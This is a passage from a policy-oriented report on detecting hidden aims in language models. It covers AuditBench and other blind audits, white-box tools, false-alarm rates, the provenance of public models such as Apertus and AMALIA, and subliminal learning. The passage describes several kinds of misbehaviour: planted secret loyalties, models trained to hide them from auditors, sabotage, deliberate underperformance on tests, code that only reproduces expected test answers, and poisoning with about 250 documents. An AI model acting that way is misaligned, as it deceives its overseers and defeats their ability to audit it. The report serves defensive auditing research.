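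The result suggests that access matters, but four teams is a small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which of the two they needed. That matters for CENIA and AI Singapore, which had only the weights.

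Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that later played the same game. The agent could chat with the model, examine its features and search its training data. It found the planted aim in 13% of runs, and it tended to fix on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. Both the feature tools and the data search were key to winning, so someone adapting a model without access to its training data would probably do worse. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

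### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

A single planted aim can't show how well audits work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each posing as an assistant from an invented company. The team planted each of 14 behaviours by two methods, and gave the models either weaker or stronger training against disclosing it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

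Five of the behaviours resemble interests that a developer might have:

- promoting itself when it summarises information;
- subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions;
- expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up;
- giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but not to other people;
- steering conversations towards emotional attachment.

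The others include flattery, invented citations and withholding information from people who might harm animals. No behaviour involved recommending the maker's products to shoppers, so AuditBench doesn't directly measure how well an audit would detect such recommendations.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model and set that model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another Claude model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 test models with each tool, so each overall rate below comes from 896 runs.

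| What the agent had | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Ordinary conversation and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues a piece of raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The tester supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
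| The same three tools, without generated prompts | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | The tool changes the model's activations to make it more candid | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and gave the agent the results. These are black-box tools, but they require control over the exact text that the model receives. A customer renting a model often lacks that control and may have only something closer to plain chat.

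The averages hide large differences between behaviours. With plain chat, the agent found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that plain chat reliably revealed self-promotion, because it appeared in nearly every answer. Plain chat often failed to reveal the loyalty to Russia and the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, which appeared only in certain contexts.

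Repeating an audit helps less because some aims are harder to find than others. If every aim had the same 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, three runs would find each one 1 − 0.645³ = 73% of the time. But if the agent always found some aims and never found others, extra runs would add nothing. The actual benefit lies between these extremes, and an adapter would do better to vary its methods than to repeat one of them. The average also depends on which behaviours are tested. With only 14, replacing one that the agent never finds with one that it always finds would raise the average by 7 percentage points.

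The team revised these figures after finding an error in the training data for half of the models, which had made some of them add an invented user's reply to their own answers. It retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The result for plain chat changed little from the earlier post's figure of about 37%.

The team also made a second set of test models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, but some may be poor tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. If a model hardly shows its behaviour, an auditor who misses it may not be at fault. The rates in the table come from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

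### Why the method of planting matters

For half of the models, Sheshadri's team planted the behaviour with sample conversations in which an assistant behaved in the chosen way. For the other half, it used invented documents that described the assistant as having the behaviour. The document-trained models were much easier to audit. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the weaker training against disclosure and 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are equal in size, so its average on the conversation-trained models must have been

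(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

Text completion probably works so well on models trained on documents because they have learned sentences that describe their behaviour, and the tool gets them to continue documents. A model trained on conversations has learned its behaviour without reading a description of it, so the auditor has to provoke the behaviour and then recognise it. Before they were trained not to disclose their behaviour, the document-trained models described it in about 51% of test answers and the conversation-trained models in about 9%.

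The conversation-trained models with the stronger training against disclosure were the hardest to audit. Success rates on them averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Training on conversations more closely resembles a vendor's post-training, so the models trained that way may be a better guide to aims introduced at that stage. But commercial models can also learn facts about themselves in training, which is how xAI explained Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. Document-style tests might work better on aims acquired that way.

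### White-box tools

White-box tools gave smaller and less consistent gains. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, the "logit lens", which shows what words a model favours partway through its calculation, and the "activation oracle", a second model trained to describe activations in words. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, the agent averaged a 46.9% success rate with these tools, compared with 40.2% with plain chat. On the conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

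A white-box tool could still help a lot with particular behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, plain chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, the autoencoder in 8 and the activation oracle in 14. Two of the black-box tools with generated prompts each succeeded in 15.

No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, but it found this in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another by using user sampling with generated prompts. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, much as in the name-swap test.

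Later work suggests that the first white-box tools could have been better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved honesty-steering tool found 83–91% of the planted behaviours in document-trained models, compared with 35–39% for the original. The improved tool did about as well as text completion on the same kind of model. The comparison did not include conversation-trained models, on which nearly every tool had struggled.

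In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a LoRA module to make a model describe what it has learned. They made several hundred copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single module to make the copies describe their own behaviours. When attached to a new copy, the module can often make it describe a behaviour that was absent from the module's training. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The revised AuditBench figure for text completion is 58.0%, so the module's lead may be smaller than their comparison indicates, although the two teams may not have tested identical models.

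The module is better suited to checking a contractor's fine-tuning than to checking a vendor's model. In two tests where the planted behaviour was new to the model, the module described it in 22% and 26% of answers. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the same behaviours were already in the model from which the team made its training copies. The second case applies to an organisation adapting a downloaded model and checking it for the vendor's aims, because those aims would already be in the model it starts from.

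The team also tried the module on a Llama replica of the model from the March 2025 game. The module brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim behind them. Finding the biases might be enough for a public body, which can respond to a model's preference for the vendor's products without knowing why the model has it.

### When a good tool does not help the investigator

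Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they ran each tool without the agent and had another AI model judge whether the output pointed towards the planted behaviour.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. When it did try prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. Having a second model write and run the prompts removed these problems, which is probably why the success rate rose so much.

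Other tools distracted the agent. Petri, an open-source auditing program, puts a model through a large set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found the concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. After reading the summaries, the agent ran its own tests on the model only about a third as often. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time on false leads.

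In other runs, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model's planted behaviour was to write programs that only reproduced the expected answers to known tests, then present them as complete solutions. The autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

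A public body choosing an auditing tool should therefore ask how often people using the tool reached the right answer, since a demonstration may show only that the tool's output contained a clue. The gap between having a clue and reaching the right answer may be narrower for experienced people, who can follow up a clue in ways the agent did not, and it may shrink as agents improve.

### What a clean audit proves

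A clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim, but by how much depends on the detection rate. The calculation also needs a starting estimate. If *p* is the chance of a hidden aim before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms on clean models, the chance that remains after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, so *p* is 10%, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. With a detection rate of 58%, it finds 58 of the 100 and misses 42. The 900 clean models also pass, so 42 of the 942 models that pass have a hidden aim, or 4.5%, which is a little less than half the starting figure.

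| Audit | Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Plain chat | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Text completion, all test models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Text completion, document-trained models only | 84.6% | 1.7% |
| Text completion, conversation-trained models only | 31.4% | 7.1% |

Lowering the chance from 10% to 1% would require a detection rate of about 91%. No tool in the table comes close to that across all the test models.

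The 10% is only an assumption, and a reasonable figure depends on the kind of aim. A deliberately planted secret loyalty may be much rarer. Mild favouritism towards the maker is more common, since Finke and Casper found it in the models of four of the seven companies they tested. If the initial chance of such favouritism is 50%, a clean audit with a 58% detection rate would still leave a 30% chance that the model has it. An adapter will learn more about this kind of bias from a test designed to measure it than from an open-ended search.

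AuditBench's scoring also makes an audit look more conclusive than it would be in practice. The agent could list ten guesses, and the judge knew the right answer. An adapter wouldn't know the answer, so it would have to test all ten guesses and could discard the correct one. Its detection rate would then be lower than 58%, and a clean result would be weaker evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

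### Whether the audits raise false alarms

AuditBench did not measure false alarms. All 56 models it audited had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told this in its instructions. The March 2025 game also used only a model with a planted aim. Relying on the figures above therefore means assuming that false alarms are rare, which neither study tested. Frequent false alarms would make a positive result much less convincing.

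Suppose the audit wrongly flagged 20% of clean models. Among the same 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 58 and wrongly flag 180, so only 24% of its alarms would be right. A clean result would also be slightly weaker evidence, because fewer clean models would pass. A model that passed would have a 42 / (42 + 720), or 5.5%, chance of having a hidden aim.

Two other blind audits included clean models, and their results differed sharply. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests. Three were clean, but the organisers had allowed models to have odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first stage, the auditors classified only one model correctly and flagged all three clean ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

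*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. A researcher at Anthropic, working with an automated auditing agent, had two hours to sort five versions of Claude, and correctly identified the three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and the two that were clean. This task was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. Two clean models are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 78%, an auditor would correctly clear both about one time in 20.

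The automated agent alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. That evidence disappeared from the overall report and the average scores because the clean models also behaved oddly at times. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An adapter's staff should also read such conversations, since an average over thousands of answers can hide a few important ones.

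### Whether real vendors are harder to audit

A real vendor's aims could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri's team used short training on one behaviour, which Minder and colleagues' results suggest may leave clearer traces than a vendor's much broader training. The AuditBench agent was also told that there was something to find. And a company that wanted to hide an aim could study the published audits and prepare its model for them.

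Other differences would make a real vendor's model easier to audit. All the AuditBench models were trained not to disclose their planted behaviour, and a company has no reason to train a model to hide a bias that the company has not noticed. Taylor and colleagues warn that directly planted behaviour may be harder to detect than behaviour that arises by accident. An adapter can also spend far longer on an audit than the AuditBench agent, which wrote only 25,000 tokens per run. The adapter knows whose interests to look for, whereas the agent had to consider any kind of behaviour.

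Knowing whom to suspect is especially useful against a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits missed a narrow secret loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when the auditor did. Inspecting the training data turned up suspicious examples. An adapter can test for loyalty to the vendor, its owner and its home government, but can seldom read the vendor's training data. This is one argument for public models with open data.

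Retraining a model may not remove a planted behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that some planted behaviours survived safety training, though Lamerton and Roger report that later researchers detected such models with simple white-box probes. Taylor and colleagues removed their own planted behaviour with brief training on the affected task, but not with training on other tasks. Fine-tuning a model to give benefits advice may therefore not remove an aim that appears only when someone asks about software suppliers.

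An adapter that has the weights can measure its own detection rate on a small scale. One staff member could fine-tune several copies of the model to favour an invented company, mix them with copies given harmless fine-tuning, and pass them all to colleagues who don't know which are which. If the colleagues found the favouritism in ten out of ten altered copies, they could be 95% confident only that they would miss it less than 26% of the time. The clean copies would show how often the colleagues raise false alarms, which they cannot learn from AuditBench.

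## Apertus and AMALIA: public models with open training data

Testing a company's finished model always leaves some doubt about the company's aims. In *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes avoiding that doubt from the start by building open-source public models that large technology companies neither license out nor control. Switzerland's Apertus and Portugal's AMALIA come close to what he wants. Their builders have published enough to show what such models cost, how well they work and how much an outsider can verify.

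### Schneier's argument and the adapters' reply

Most of Schneier's premises concern incentives. Google's founders warned in 1998 that advertising gives a search engine reasons to return worse results. Google later sold ads, first in separate boxes and then mixed in with the results. Schneier expects AI companies to do the same more effectively, because people will confide in an assistant and treat it as a friend. He thinks the companies' motive to influence users is too strong for transparency alone to control.

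Schneier's other premises are that outsiders don't know how companies train their models, what hidden instructions they add or what biases the models have. He also concedes that someone can poison a model in a way that even a person inspecting the training data would miss.

That concession counts against public models too, because their builders collect text from the same web as everyone else. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number needed hardly changed with the amount of other training text. Outsiders can search published training data for such documents, but they may not find them.

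Schneier's case therefore depends mainly on incentives. A public builder has the advantage of having no ads to sell, but it answers to a government, and the Chinese rules behind DeepSeek's censorship show that governments also have an interest in what models say. An auditor of a public model should worry more about how it describes the ministry that funded it than about its shopping advice.

The argument is also stronger against renting a model than against downloading one, because after a download only the interests trained into the weights remain. Schneier and Sanders, in *Trust Issues in AI*, still object to Meta's downloadable Llama because Meta keeps the training data secret, expects to profit from the model's use and gives nobody else a say in the next version. They praise SEA-LION as a public alternative, although its developer, AI Singapore, had already begun building on Llama when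 they wrote in December 2024.

Those who adapt commercial models reply that a public model costs too much and does too little, as AI Singapore's choice illustrates. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, support public AI but accept that it must be competitive with private options or risk irrelevance. They define it as AI that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and they allow some versions to use privately developed models. By that definition, a ministry running an adapted Llama could count as public AI, though Schneier would disagree because Meta made the weights.

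### What Apertus cost and how well it works

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a family of fully open models from Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training both models from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

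Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 50 times as much computing as adapting Latam-GPT, which would cost $9–18 million at the prices CENIA's team used. The builders used up to 4,096 chips at once. Even the final stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, drew on a mix of about 225 billion tokens, three-quarters as many as CENIA's whole adaptation.

The builders also followed stricter data rules than most companies:

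- They checked robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect. If a site had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, they removed its text from older collections too, back to 2013. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others.
- They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in web text with markers.
- In nine languages, they removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.
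- They left about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation, so that the model could not learn whole passages by heart. It did not recite test passages even after seeing them 128 times.

Some of these rules reduced performance. When the team dropped fine-tuning examples with restrictive licences, an early 8-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU test fell from 54% to 39%. Its scores on the other tests changed by less than 5 points.

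For controversial questions, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles and had a language model judge answers against it. The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Of the survey responses that took a side, 97% agreed that chatbots should follow the principles. This is more consultation than most adapters attempt, but few people would reject a principle such as preventing harm, and people who agree on the principles may still disagree about how to apply them to a disputed vote.

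Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* reports that the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size on the project's own benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and logic. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at its release. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that being truly open probably rules out some data, which affects performance. His team still built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

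CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The new version accepts images and audio and can reason before it answers. The 70-billion-parameter model also underwent continued pretraining on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in an assistant that answers residents' questions about the city. The assistant's main version runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Apertus followed instructions better than before and more readily declined to answer when it lacked information. It still lagged behind commercial models at keeping to its sources, which Liip considers the most important criterion and which would also concern a service like GOV.UK Chat. Liip has not yet used Apertus 1.5 for a client.

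Apertus is better suited to translation. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, mainly for its migration office, which handles several languages and sensitive files. Swissinfo counts over four million downloads of Apertus but only about 70 known deployments.

Version 1.5 was also less open when it came out. The technical report, benchmark results, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) were to follow in the coming weeks, according to the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Anyone who needed the full record in July had to use the older, weaker version.

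### AMALIA: adapting a model that no company made

Portuguese universities and research institutes made AMALIA, published in March 2026, by adapting EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages. EuroLLM-9B was publicly funded, and its data and code are open. Portugal therefore got some of the savings of adapting an existing model without using a company's weights. Portugal's recovery plan paid for the work, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center supplied the computing.

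According to the *AMALIA Technical Report*, the team changed the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining. It combined four sources:

- 40 billion tokens from EuroLLM's original training mixture;
- another 60 billion, with more computer code and longer documents;
- 1.4 billion synthetic tokens for practice with long texts;
- 5.8 billion tokens from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's web archive, after removing Brazilian sites.

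The archive text made up only about 5% of the data in the phase. Some of AMALIA's developers also work on EuroLLM, so an outside team might find the same job harder.

The team then fine-tuned the model on sample answers and trained it on preferred and rejected ones. All three steps took about 26,000 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, the rate that seemed plausible for Latam-GPT, they would cost about $104,000.

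The team tested AMALIA in European Portuguese against other public models and companies' models. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each model wrote European rather than Brazilian Portuguese when asked to.

| Model | Academic exam (MMLU) | School mathematics | Portuguese school exams | Use of European Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 52.7 | 52.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 |
| AMALIA | 58.8 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 95.9 |
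| Apertus 8B | 57.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.9 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.0 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 88.3 |

AMALIA writes the right variety of Portuguese more reliably than any other model in the table, and it improved on EuroLLM without getting worse at mathematics. It scored about as well as Llama 3.1 8B on the two sets of exams. But Qwen and Gemma beat it by about 13 points on Portugal's school exams, so a service that mainly needs correct answers would do better with either of them. Gemma is somewhat larger than AMALIA, but Qwen is not. The AMALIA team made its own language test and did not test for political or commercial slant.

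### Checking how a model was made

Public models can make up for some of this weakness by being easier to verify. Verification by provenance means checking a model's training record as well as its behaviour. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant certain behaviours that no efficient test of the finished model will find. Better tools could raise the AuditBench agent's detection rates, but no practical tool would detect planted behaviour of this kind, so the best remaining evidence is how the model was made.

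With public data, code and checkpoints, an outsider can do several things that CENIA cannot do with Llama.

An auditor can search the training text to count how often a company, party or ministry appears, and read the passages about it. Apertus is useful for practice because its builders deliberately added a small set of poisoned examples for research and published the set. Without that disclosure, an auditor would have had to find the examples among trillions of tokens.

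Staff can compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If the model praises a supplier, they can put the same question to earlier checkpoints to see when the praise first appeared, then read the text added at that stage. Nobody can tell which step lowered Latam-GPT's scores because it lacks such copies.

An auditor can repeat part of the training by starting from one checkpoint, training on the published text, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. A large difference would suggest that the published record is incomplete. The two will rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers in different orders, so a very small alteration could go unnoticed.

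Repeating 1% of the larger Apertus model's training would take about half the computing of Latam-GPT's adaptation and cost $90,000–180,000, which a national audit office could afford. Repeating the whole run would need thousands of chips for weeks, so only large companies and supercomputing centres could do it. AMALIA's pretraining phase took 80 hours on 256 chips, or about $82,000 at the same hourly price. But that phase starts from EuroLLM's weights, so whoever repeats it still has to trust EuroLLM or check its training too.

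Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either project's training. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, argues that an open licence does not make a system accessible to people who lack the computing power and expertise to use it. Checking a system also takes computing power and expertise, so a town council gains from Apertus's open record only if somebody with more resources examines it and publishes the result.

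Companies that release weights disclose far less. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documents for 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining, such as naming data sources and reporting the computing used.

| | Open-weight models | Fully open models |
|---|---|---|
| Releases scored | 27 | 14 |
| Average score out of 24 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Range | 1–10 | 14–18 |
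| Gave enough information to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Gave access to the training code | 0 | 14 |

Part of the gap results from the method, because Islam and Zaman sorted the models by whether their data and code were available. Developers stated how much data they used for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but adequately explained how they obtained it for only five. Newer versions often did worse. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Meta named its sources and their proportions for the first Llama, but gave no equivalent list for Llama 3.1, the version that CENIA adapted.

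Fully open models had gaps too. None of the 14 met the requirement on the mix of languages, and no release of either kind adequately reported how much its training text overlapped with its tests. AI Singapore can change suppliers, but switching between open-weight vendors will not give it a complete training record.

### Companies' text in public models

A public model can still learn from companies' models, because its builders often use those models to write fine-tuning examples. Some of what it learns this way may not be visible to someone reading the examples.

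In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, and the team also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. After training on the remaining numbers, the student gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on a normal teacher's numbers.

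The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, or the reverse. A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical weights, and that the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's output will differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

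Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, even if the text is about something else. If the two models start from different weights, Δ describes changes to weights that the student doesn't have, and the argument fails.

The AMALIA team's data table shows that other developers' models generated much of the fine-tuning data. The team generated about 17% of the fine-tuning tokens with AI models, using Google's Gemma 3 27B for the European Portuguese answers and a DeepSeek model for a small English safety set. Another 57% came from collections published by NVIDIA, and models from other companies, including DeepSeek, generated much of that material. The two sets that the team listed as written by hand made up about 0.002% of the tokens. In the later preference training, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B supplied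 the preferred answers for mathematics.

Apertus has similar sources. About 7% of its 4.2 million fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For preference training, two of Meta's models and three of Alibaba's answered about 450,000 prompts, and Apertus learned from some of those answers alongside its own. A grading model built on Llama scored the answers to ordinary questions.

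Alibaba's Qwen3 32B also labeled which questions were controversial enough for the Swiss charter to apply. Its labels matched human labels 73% of the time. If it labeled a disputed question about China uncontroversial, the charter would not have applied to the answers. The builders published this procedure, so outsiders can look for such cases.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain much in either model, because neither EuroLLM nor Apertus started from the weights of Gemma, Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek. It is a more serious possibility for Latam-GPT. If Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote CENIA's sample answers, the two models shared a base, and some of what Meta taught the Instruct model could have passed to Latam-GPT through those answers. CENIA's continued pretraining had already changed the weights, which may have weakened the effect.

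The greater risk for AMALIA and Apertus is slant that people could see in the training text if they read enough of it. Naseh and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model on a few dozen censored answers was enough to teach it censorship. The AMALIA team removed examples in which other models referred to themselves, and the Apertus team removed examples that named companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither filter would catch an answer that calls Taiwan part of China without mentioning DeepSeek.

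Because AMALIA's sources are public, somebody could search them for such answers, replace the doubtful ones and fine-tune the model again. The original fine-tuning took 76 hours on 64 chips, which would cost about $19,000 at $4 per chip per hour. Good replacements would be harder to get. The team used Gemma because it was the best open model they could find for European Portuguese, and paying people to write hundreds of millions of tokens would cost far more than the fine-tuning.
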